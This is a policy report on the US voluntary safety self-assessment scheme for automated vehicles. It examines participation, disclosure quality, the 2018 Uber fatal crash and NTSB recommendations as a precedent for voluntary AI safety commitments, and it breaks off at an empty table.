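# US voluntary automated vehicle self-assessment as a precedent for voluntary AI safety commitments

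## How vehicle self-assessments and voluntary AI commitments work

A Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) is a public document in which a company that develops driverless vehicles describes how it deals with safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began inviting companies to publish these documents in September 2017. No company has to write one, and NHTSA does not approve what companies publish. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have made public safety promises to governments on similar terms. The vehicle scheme is about six years older, so it offers an early record of what such arrangements produce and what happens to them over time.

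The invitation covers automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and an ADS is Level 3 or higher. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need that person while it operates within its set conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would drive itself in all conditions. Driver-assistance features that need a person's constant attention are Level 2 at most, so the invitation doesn't cover them.

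### Sale without federal approval

In many countries, a carmaker needs government approval of a vehicle type before selling it. NHTSA has explained that the US government issues no such approvals or advance permits. Under the US system, called self-certification, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and then put them on sale.

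The FMVSS are binding performance rules for particular parts and functions of a vehicle, such as brakes, lamps, tires and occupant crash protection. NHTSA (2020) describes them as a minimum threshold. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which authorizes the standards, prohibits the sale of a vehicle that does not meet them.

NHTSA does most of its checking after vehicles are sold. It can test them for compliance, investigate them and order recalls. It can order a recall when a vehicle breaches an FMVSS, or when a vehicle that meets every standard has a safety-related defect. The defect power is important for driverless cars because it lets NHTSA seek a recall of software that drives dangerously even if no FMVSS covers it. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 NHTSA guidance that created the self-assessment, stated that this power applies to ADS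 just as it does to older technology.

The weakness is that evidence of a defect usually comes from vehicles already on the road. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), safety advocates generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before the technology goes into use.

### Why no federal standard tests the driving

American vehicle law assumes a human driver. The federal government regulates the vehicle, including its brakes, while the states give drivers road tests, license them, and enforce traffic law. Driving software is part of the vehicle, so its design is a federal matter, but federal vehicle rules never included a driving test because the driver was assumed to be a person licensed by a state.

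Many of the standards assume a human driver. FMVSS 103 and 104 require defrosters and wipers so that a person can see out, FMVSS 102 requires a display of the gear position, and FMVSS 110 puts a tire placard on the "driver's side". In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to all four for vehicles without manual controls. Meanwhile, a company whose vehicle cannot meet a standard needs an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received one that year for up to 2,500 vehicles annually over two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It was the first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis built without standard features such as a steering wheel or pedals, according to a client briefing by the lawyer Kara Fischer, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026). Zoox needed the exemption because of the missing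 equipment. A company that installs its software in an ordinary car with every control the FMVSS require needs no federal exemption, however well or badly the software drives, though some states require a permit.

The Safety Act also limits new standards. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), an FMVSS must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. Its tests must also allow a manufacturer to make sure that a vehicle will pass. A brake standard can meet these requirements by specifying a speed, a surface and a stopping distance. Driving in traffic is harder to specify because the same maneuver can be right or wrong depending on what a cyclist does next. If the test scenes are fixed, developers may also prepare for those scenes in particular.

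No uniform approach to assessing ADS safety exists, according to the entry for a planned rule on ADS performance in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced the start of work on the rule. The agenda lists it at the "prerule" stage, with a first formal request for comments planned for October 2026. NHTSA aims to identify "behavioral competencies", the traffic situations a system must be able to handle, and to find a repeatable test for each. A three-year, $5 million research consortium is to gather data for the standards.

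Part of the difficulty is in American law rather than the technology. In June 2026 the United States joined other countries in voting for a UN technical regulation on ADS. The draft regulation required the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone has to judge whether that argument is good enough, and the FMVSS format, with its objective tests, leaves little room for such judgment.

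### Guidance, orders, standards and statutes

"Rules" for driverless cars can mean four quite different things in the United States, and they differ most in who has to obey.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who must obey | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Everyone the text covers, including the agency that applies it | The penalties the statute sets, through agencies and courts |
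| Binding standard (an FMVSS) | NHTSA, by public rulemaking under a statute | Every manufacturer of the vehicles or equipment it covers | No lawful sale; recall of vehicles already sold; civil penalties |
| Agency order | NHTSA, using powers a statute gives it | The companies the order names | Civil penalties and court action |
| Guidance | NHTSA or its parent department | Nobody | Nothing |

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, the best-known order in this field, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automation. NHTSA describes it as an enforcement tool. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes inconsistently, through the press, the police or companies that chose to report them.

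The self-assessment belongs in the bottom row. NHTSA wrote in 2017 that its guidance was "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, whose *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires a prominent statement that guidance does not bind the public whenever that guidance recommends conduct beyond what the law requires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of guidance documents in administrative enforcement cases* also bars the department's enforcement attorneys from offering a company's disregard of guidance as proof that it broke the law.

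Guidance can still change what companies do, so the department's rule requires a good-faith estimate of what compliance would cost them. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimated that one self-assessment would take 600 hours of work, or roughly $70,000 in labor.

### What a self-assessment contains

The 2017 guidance names 12 safety elements and asks companies to describe how they address each one:

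1. System safety: the engineering process for finding hazards and designing against them.
2. Operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which the company designed the system.
3. Object and event detection and response: how the system notices and reacts to other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and to oddities such as a police officer directing traffic.
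4. Fallback (minimal risk condition): what the vehicle does when the system fails or leaves its domain, for example stopping outside the flow of traffic.
5. Validation methods: the mix of simulation, track tests and road tests behind the company's claims.
6. Human machine interface: how the vehicle communicates with its driver, its passengers and people outside.
7. Vehicle cybersecurity: protection against attacks on the vehicle's systems.
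8. Crashworthiness: protection of occupants, and the effect of an unoccupied vehicle on whatever it hits.
9. Post-crash ADS behavior: steps such as shutting off the fuel pump and moving off the road.
10. Data recording: data from which investigators can reconstruct a crash, including whether the person or the system was in control.
11. Consumer education and training: what staff, dealers and users learn about the system's limits.
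12. Federal, state and local laws: how the system follows traffic law, and what it does when safety calls for breaking it, as in crossing a double line to pass a broken-down car.

The list covers many topics but requires little detail on each. NHTSA asked for "concise information" and advised companies to leave out anything confidential. For each element, it suggested a line stating that the company had considered it or that it did not apply. The agency also supplied an example, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which covers the crashworthiness of an imaginary four-seat Level 4 vehicle. In nearly every entry, NHTSA asks for a summary, such as of crash simulations, benchmarks, or measures to protect child passengers. The template sets no pass mark and requires no particular figure. According to the guidance, this is because no single standard existed for measuring a company's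 methods, which each company was free to choose.

NHTSA says the document should show the public, particularly states and consumers, that a company is considering the safety aspects of its ADS, communicating and collaborating with the Department of Transportation, encouraging the industry to set its own safety norms, and building public trust through transparent testing and deployment. These four purposes do not include providing evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. A company could honestly serve all four without giving readers enough information to tell whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do.

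The company publishes its self-assessment, usually on its own website, in any format it chooses. It may send NHTSA a courtesy copy but doesn't have to. NHTSA links to assessments on a web page called the VSSA Index, but a listing there is not an endorsement. The agency encourages companies to publish before they test or deploy, but they need not wait for a response, and NHTSA does not give one. Confusingly, NHTSA's public web page *Automated Driving Systems* describes companies as submitting assessments to NHTSA and lists six purposes instead of four. One of the six is to show that NHTSA is monitoring the safety of ADS, which is hard to reconcile with a document the agency need not receive and does not approve.

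NHTSA has used the self-assessments as a starting point for research meetings with developers, and it reports that states with permit systems review them before issuing a permit. A state can therefore give some weight to a self-assessment even though the document has none in federal law. However, the 2017 guidance urged states not to turn its contents into legal requirements.

That guidance is still NHTSA's most recent on the subject. The agency is working on a successor, and NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release the draft chapter by chapter.

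### The same arrangement in AI

A voluntary AI commitment is a company's public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that internal and external experts would test their AI systems before release, and that they would share information about managing risks. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

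In both fields the company decides whether to take part, and the government can request and publicize participation but not require it. General laws against deceiving consumers or investors may still apply to a company that lies in public, but they would apply even if there were no voluntary scheme.

Each vehicle developer writes its own self-assessment, whereas the AI companies agreed, in 2023 and again in 2024, to a common text that governments published. A self-assessment mainly describes what a company does now. It can be vague, out of date or false, but it commits the company to little. The AI commitments concern future conduct, so an outsider can at least ask later whether the company kept its word. The closest AI equivalent to a self-assessment is the frontier safety framework that the Seoul commitments called for, in which a company publishes which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous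 and what it will do when a model reaches them.

### Five questions about a voluntary scheme

Judging schemes like these requires asking who takes part, how much they disclose, who checks their disclosures, whether the terms stay in place after a change of government, and what happens to binding rules in the meantime.

The number of participants means little without knowing how many companies could have taken part. In October 2024, NHTSA counted 59 automated vehicle developers by combining its own index with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had reported crashes. It found that 27 of the 59 had published something. Which companies stay out matters as much as how many, because a company with a poor safety record has the least reason to describe it.

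A company can address all 12 elements in its self-assessment and still give readers almost no information. Test results, failure rates and the conditions under which a system performs badly are more useful than descriptions of the company's procedures, but companies also have the most reason to withhold them.

Verification means that someone other than the discloser checks whether a claim is true. The extent of verification is easy to overstate, since a government that only confirms that a document exists has not verified any of the claims in it. An independent assessment, in which a party outside the company reviews its safety evidence, goes much further, but its value depends on how much the company lets the assessor see and on who pays for it.

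How long a policy lasts depends largely on its legal form. An agency can replace guidance by publishing a new document, and the 2017 guidance replaced a policy that was only a year old. Binding rules can also be changed, but more slowly. The Department of Transportation repealed its procedures for guidance in April 2021. To restore them, it had to publish a proposal in May 2025, take comments and issue a final rule, which took effect in May 2026. No such procedure protects a promise made to one administration, and the next administration may stop asking about it.

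The effect on binding rules is the hardest of the five to establish. A voluntary scheme can make later legislation easier by showing regulators what companies can report and getting companies used to reporting it. It can also replace legislation by letting a government cite the scheme while doing nothing else. Outside observers may be unable to tell for years which is happening, and a standard may be missing for other reasons, such as the Safety Act's objectivity requirement.

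## Who published a self-assessment and what it disclosed

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, published the first self-assessment, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, in October 2017, a month after NHTSA's invitation. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that wanted binding rules, reported in its statement *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that no other company had published one by January 2018, although 49 held permits to test in California. Ford and General Motors had done so by September 2018, bringing the total to three, according to *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018).

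NHTSA could not penalize companies for failing to publish a self-assessment, so it praised those that did. Its press release *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* commended 12 organizations in the first half of 2019 for their "commitment to prioritizing safety," although the agency does not review what companies write. *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a set of slides by an NHTSA official, listed 16 self-assessments in June 2019. By the end of 2020 the agency knew of 26, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statement* (2021).

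### Participation in 2024

The fullest participation figures come from filings with the Office of Management and Budget. A federal agency that asks the public for information, even when responding is voluntary, has to estimate the effort involved and renew its approval from that office every few years.

In a 2025 filing, NHTSA reported that 27 of 59 developers had an entry on the VSSA Index as of October 2024. Staff checked for companies that no longer operated in the United States before settling on the total of 59. Four of the 27 links were broken, and two led to ordinary web pages instead of a structured document.

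| Entries counted | Number | Share of 59 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 27 | 46% | Companies that published something at some time |
| Without the four inactive links | 23 | 39% | Companies whose disclosure a reader could still open through the index |
| Without the inactive links and the two web pages | 21 | 36% | Companies with a structured self-assessment that a reader could still open |

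NHTSA accepts self-assessments in any format, so 46% is a fair figure for the share of companies that responded. In 2024, a reader could compare documents from only 36% of companies.

All three shares are probably a little high, because a company that published is automatically on NHTSA's list, while one that published nothing is there only if it held a California permit or reported a crash. A developer that tested only in other states and reported no crash would be missing. Each company also counts once, whatever its size, so the shares don't show how much of the country's driverless driving the documents cover.

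Participation had barely changed in four years. At the end of 2020, NHTSA compared 26 self-assessments with 58 California permit holders, a ratio of 45%, although some publishers may not have held a permit.

### Forecasts and dates that do not fit

NHTSA had allowed for far more documents than companies published. It first assumed that 60 companies would each publish once a year. In 2021 it changed this to once every three years, or 20 documents a year, and in 2025 it cut the estimate to four a year. The estimate of 20 was closer to a ceiling than a prediction, since NHTSA described 60 companies as a high-end number for calculating paperwork. But NHTSA did expect companies to update their documents, and it concluded that they didn't.

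The estimate of four is based on a table in the 2025 filing that assigns 21 documents to years: one each to 2018 and 2019, three to 2020, four to 2021, two to 2022, six to 2023 and four to 2024. The average is three a year over all seven years and four a year over the last three.

At least two documents in the table must carry a date later than their first publication. The table has only five documents dated before 2021, or 11 if all six undated entries are that old, but NHTSA had already counted 26 by then. Departures from the industry explain part of the gap. Of the 16 documents that Williams listed in June 2019, five belonged to companies whose links NHTSA has since removed. But ten of the others were still live in 2026, and at most eight documents in the table are from 2018 or 2019, even counting every undated entry.

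Staff most likely recorded the date of whichever version they found at each link in 2024. If so, some of the "new" documents of recent years are revisions, and fewer than four companies a year have been joining. It would also mean that companies had been updating their documents. According to the 2025 filing, however, NHTSA knew of no company among the 27 that had updated its full self-assessment, and of two that had added an appendix.

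Waymo (2020) is a complete new edition of the company's 2017 report, with the mileage on public roads updated from 3.5 million to more than 20 million. VentureBeat's *Waymo’s driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* reports that Waymo had released a report every year since October 2017. NHTSA may have missed the updates because its index linked to a general address on Waymo's website, where Waymo could replace the old edition without any change to the index.

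Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, has also published twice, though its second document came after NHTSA's count. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) replaced its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2021) and has a section on developments since the first. The two are five years apart, a long interval for a company that tests software changes daily. Motional warns that the document may not fully match its current practices.

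### Missing companies

NHTSA's index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, had 26 live entries in 2026. One of the newest came from Einride, a maker of electric trucks without a driver's cab, which published its self-assessment in March 2026 (Awan, 2026). Below the live entries, NHTSA lists nine companies whose links it removed because they no longer worked, including Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and TuSimple. The public can therefore lose access to a self-assessment when a company closes its program or reorganizes its website.

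NHTSA's lists of live and removed entries are incomplete. BMW published a self-assessment for a Level 3 highway system in July 2020, according to Electronic Design's *BMW Takes Self-Driving to Level 3 Automation* (2020), and NHTSA posted it. It is now on neither list, and NHTSA's page does not explain why. BMW may have withdrawn the document, or NHTSA may have dropped the link without recording it. A joint document from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch on Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which was on the 2019 list, is also missing from both. Counting these two, at least 37 disclosures have appeared on the index.

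Tesla is on neither list. The invitation covers the robotaxi service Tesla opened in Austin, Texas, in 2025, but not the driver-assistance features in its ordinary cars.

### The work behind a document

NHTSA expects a self-assessment to take 600 hours. At $117.66 an hour, its estimate of an engineering manager's pay and benefits, that comes to $70,596. It allots 90 hours each to fallback, validation methods and data recording, and 25 each to cybersecurity and crashworthiness. Agency staff need less than an hour to read a self-assessment and about two minutes to post the link, for a total cost to the government of $256.24 a year.

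NHTSA once estimated that its guidance might prompt each company to spend another 835 hours on safety analysis and record-keeping. In 2021 it removed those hours from its estimate because it had concluded that companies did no additional documentation and were summarizing records they already kept as part of normal engineering. This conclusion counts against the hope that writing a self-assessment makes a developer more careful, though NHTSA did not explain its basis.

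### Four companies on validation

Companies' self-assessments vary widely in how much they disclose, which is easiest to see by comparing them on a single element. For validation methods, the 2017 guidance suggests tests of normal driving, crash avoidance and fallback.

Apple's *Our Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019) is seven pages long, with one page on verification. Apple says new software must pass simulation tests against "predetermined criteria" and then closed-course tests before the company releases it in stages to vehicles on public roads. Apple doesn't state the criteria, and the page contains no figures.

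Toyota (2020) covers validation in two short paragraphs. Engineers review and test the code, run the system in simulation, and try the vehicle on a closed course before taking it onto public roads. Toyota gives no figure for validation comparable to those it gives on other subjects. For example, it reports that its safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel of test cars and take over when necessary, receive 168 hours of training, and that its long-distance laser sensors have a range of up to 200 meters.

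The 2020 edition of Waymo's self-assessment has a chapter on testing. It uses a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona, to show how engineers rebuild an intersection in simulation, then vary the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights to produce thousands of versions of the scenario. It also describes a 91-acre mock city in California where staff have jumped out of portable toilets and thrown stacks of paper in front of the sensors. The Department of Transportation had recommended that automated vehicles demonstrate at least 28 basic driving skills, such as unprotected left turns, and Waymo says it tests thousands of variations of the skills on an expanded list.

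An engineer could learn a good deal from these pages about how Waymo designs its tests, but they don't state how well the car has to perform. Waymo gives no pass mark for the left turn, no failure rate and no account of a test that delayed a release.

Motional's 2026 self-assessment distinguishes simulations built from scratch from replays of events recorded on the road. The company says that every major software release goes through 15 years' worth of simulated driving. It mentions pass/fail criteria for both kinds of simulation but doesn't state them.

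The companies that disclose more detail mostly give figures for effort, such as miles, hours, acres and numbers of scenarios. These figures don show whether a system is safe, because a developer could report 15 years of simulated driving even if the simulations showed its car hitting cyclists.

Some errors also suggest that the documents get little outside scrutiny. On the same page, Waymo puts its simulated driving at around 20 million miles a day in the text and at up to 8 million in a caption, and only Waymo could say which figure is right. A graphic in the 2020 edition gives the number of Americans aged 40 and over with impaired vision as 12 billion. Motional refers readers to a "Section 6(c)" that is not in its table of contents.

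Williams acknowledged in 2019 that some companies took a basic approach while others discussed each element at length. The slides include descriptions of fallback from four unnamed companies. One company explains that after a collision or a critical fault in the safety controller, the car turns on its hazard lights, sounds the horn, holds the steering where it was and slows at a constant rate until it stops. Another writes only that the system chooses an appropriate "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" state and then slows down or pulls over as appropriate. An outsider could object to the first description on the grounds that holding the steering in its last position could be a poor choice on a bend, but the second is too vague to criticize in this way.

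### Brochures and missing crash rates

Critics called the documents advertising almost as soon as the first one was published. Consumer Watchdog said that Waymo's 2017 report read "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety assessment, though it allowed that Waymo had at least done something. Safety advocates made the same complaint to Laing about the first three reports. They were campaigning for regulation, but Michael Ramsey, an industry analyst at the research firm Gartner, held much the same view. When FreightWaves interviewed him, 24 companies had published assessments, and he found some fairly detailed but still closer to marketing than to engineering analysis.

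The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy group, was more favorable. In *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, written when 19 companies had published self-assessments, it said that these had generally come to include more information over time and ranked BMW's among the most thorough. Eno's judgment was not based on scoring, but it is consistent with the growth in material from Apple's seven pages to BMW's treatment of all 12 elements.

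Eno's review also shows that a fuller self-assessment can still omit a crucial figure. Safety in a Level 3 car depends heavily on how much warning the driver gets before having to take over. BMW's longest section covered communication between car and driver, but it described the handover period only as "several seconds". According to Eno, no other company had set out a specific handover procedure either.

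EE Times Europe (2021) blamed NHTSA for not requiring companies to report any specific data or use a standard format. The agency's template is for summaries, so companies that write brochures are doing roughly what it asked.

In its comments on the 2025 filing, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, was pleased that NHTSA would keep asking for self-assessments. According to NHTSA, the institute objected that the agency did not ask companies for a plan to collect and share the information outsiders would need to confirm or contradict their safety claims, which was the most important omission. It wanted each company to describe where it would publish its crash and exposure data.

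Exposure means the amount of driving done, usually in miles. A fleet with ten crashes in one million miles crashes 100 times as often as a fleet with ten crashes in 100 million miles. A fair comparison with human drivers also depends on where and when the miles were driven, because city streets and empty highways carry different risks. Companies must report certain crashes under the Standing General Order, but crash reports without mileage can't be used to calculate a crash rate. In a later comment, IIHS was still asking NHTSA to require companies to report mileage in a standard form.

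A company could have met the institute's request by describing a plan, without including any crash rates in its self-assessment. NHTSA called the comment valuable but changed nothing, saying that any new request would require revising the 2017 guidance and that no revision was under way.

### Why silence costs so little

Economic theory gives a reason to expect better from voluntary disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the argument that if buyers treat silence as bad news, nearly every seller will choose to disclose without a law requiring it. Economists now call this the unravelling argument.

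Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers value a silent company at the average score of all the silent companies. If no company discloses its score, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent companies falls to 25, and every company above 25 gains by disclosing. The average then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst company has no reason to disclose.

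A cost of disclosure stops the process early. If companies scoring below *t* stay silent, their average score is *t*/2. With a disclosure cost of *c*, measured in the same points, a company scoring exactly *t* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. In NHTSA's count, 32 of 59 companies, or 54%, had published nothing. For cost alone to explain that, *c* would have to be 27 points, more than a quarter of the difference in value between the safest possible company and the most dangerous. Spending $70,596 to write an assessment is hardly that large a cost for a company that builds driverless cars. Fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors could add to the cost, but several of the argument's other conditions fail here as well.

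The argument assumes that a company can withhold its score but can't successfully lie about it. Nobody checks a self-assessment. General laws against deception may deter a false mileage figure, but a claim that testing is "rigorous" is too vague to disprove.

More fundamentally, a self-assessment contains no score. In the model, customers learn exactly how good each disclosing company is, but someone who reads about Apple's criteria and Waymo's mock city can't tell which cars are safer. A dangerous company could write either document for about the same money as a safe one. Publication is therefore weak evidence of safety, and readers have little reason to think worse of a company that hasn't published.

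A company may also have innocent reasons for not publishing a self-assessment. A start-up with a few test cars, for example, may not have driven enough to know its own crash rate. NHTSA attributed its low forecast to the companies' maturity, the state of their technology and their partnerships, and did not suggest that any of the 32 was hiding something.

Few people view the index. NHTSA reported 33,832 page views between January 2018 and late December 2020, or about 31 a day for all the companies together. Passengers who distrust a robotaxi company can refuse to ride, but many of the people at risk, such as pedestrians, are not customers and don't have that option. State officials have more power because some of them review self-assessments before granting a permit, which gives companies that want a permit from those states a reason to write one.

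Unravelling may have begun outside the self-assessments, where companies can publish something closer to a score. On its website, Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers and reports fewer crashes that cause injuries. The theory predicts that a company with good results will publish them, and that the next-safest company will then feel pressure to publish its own. In its 2026 self-assessment, Motional refers to favorable crash analyses published by its peers. For its own cars, it reports more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", but does not say how many other incidents there were or who decided fault.

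## The 2018 Uber crash and the call for mandatory assessments

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB finds the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. Investigators obtained Uber's sensor data, videos and internal policies. This evidence allows an unusually direct comparison between what the company was doing and what a self-assessment might have told the public.

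### What the car detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other", and predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk.

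| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
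| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an emergency, but the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

The one-second delay at the end was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking harder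 to reduce the impact.

The delay probably made less difference than the misclassification, though it attracted a lot of attention. Had braking begun 1.2 seconds before impact and built up at the maximum permitted rate, it would have reduced the car's speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy,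 and an unmodified Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the 2018 crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept the Volvo system on.

### The operator and the company

Uber's main protection against software failures was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. It listed further factors, including Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

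People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had used two people per car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave the second person's note-taking job to the driver so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

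Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on video breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team. The division lacked a formal safety plan and a manager for the safety of its road operations. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also covered that job.

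### A self-assessment after the fact

Uber had published no self-assessment when Herzberg died, six months after NHTSA's invitation, so the Tempe crash did not expose a false one. Uber broke no rule by not publishing. The NTSB dates the company's first self-assessment to November 2, 2018, seven and a half months after the crash. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) reported that five other companies had published before Uber. By then Uber had a strong motive to publish, since the 70-page report was meant to help it win approval to restart testing, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*.

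The report covered some of the failings much better than others. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed it in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (Koopman, 2018) and thought Uber's materials were perhaps the most thorough any company had released. They covered operators' duties, training and safety culture at length. Uber had also commissioned and published a law firm's outside review of its safety culture. The materials gave much less detail on software. They explained how the cars used perception, but Koopman found no plan for validating it beyond road testing and possibly some simulation. He also saw no formal safety case, though Uber said it was working on one.

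Even on operators, Uber described its new procedures but gave no results. Koopman wanted figures on how often operators became distracted, because without them outsiders couldn't tell whether supervision was working "until a crash is in the news". A similar report published in 2017, the year before the crash, could truthfully have described a phone ban, a three-week training course and a camera in every car.

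### What the NTSB recommended

In November 2019 the NTSB made two recommendations to NHTSA. The first, H-19-47, was to require anyone who tests or intends to test a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a self-assessment. The second, H-19-48, was to evaluate the self-assessments continually and determine whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its operators.

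The board considered the existing scheme weak. NHTSA's guidance gave companies little detail on how to meet its 12 safety elements, and nobody assessed whether they had met them. On monitoring the driver's attention, the most important issue in Tempe, the guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether such monitoring would be "reasonable and appropriate". States had no federal judgment to rely on when deciding whether to allow testing, and Arizona required no application when a car had an operator inside. The board thought a mandatory assessment with NHTSA's approval would set a minimum standard for testing and help states assess developers.

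The board conceded that there was no standard measure of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings. It said a reviewer should therefore judge all the relevant safety areas together, particularly where there was nothing to measure. It also limited both recommendations to testing. It thought a framework for testing was attainable, even though standards for finished vehicles were not yet.

In a separate, blunter statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash predictable and avoidable. He wanted NHTSA to put safety ahead of technological progress.

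### NHTSA's replies

The NTSB (2019) sent NHTSA the two recommendations on December 11 and asked for an answer within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) answered on March 6 and declined both for now. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information for safety, and it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to re-examine the recommendations once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

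Almost five years later, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the scheme. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, supported the renewal but wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient", and pointed to the same two recommendations. In its 2025 supporting statement, NHTSA replied that the assessment would stay voluntary because the 2017 guidance made it voluntary. On evaluation, it said that the document is "not subject to federal approval" and exists to show the public and the states that developers are considering safety, and that research on ways to evaluate ADS safety was continuing. NHTSA has implemented neither recommendation.

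The first part of that answer is circular, because the NTSB was asking NHTSA to change the guidance. The second part accurately describes the document's purpose but doesn't address whether someone should check test programs.

The same filing shows how little federal attention the scheme receives. The scheme costs the government $256.24 a year, which pays for four hours of an analyst's time and includes nothing for review or approval. NHTSA had earlier estimated about $1,126, when it expected more documents.

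The filing omits Uber's update as well as Waymo's. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reports that Uber filed what its head of safety, Nat Beuse, called a "complete update" with the agency in August 2020. Beuse, a former senior NHTSA official, said a handful of companies had done the same.

### Whether a reviewer would have caught the failings

NHTSA objected that there was no agreed way to judge a self-assessment. Whether that objection applies to the Tempe crash depends on which failing the reviewer is looking for.

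| Failing | Could a reader of Uber's submission have found it? | What a reviewer could have compared it with in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
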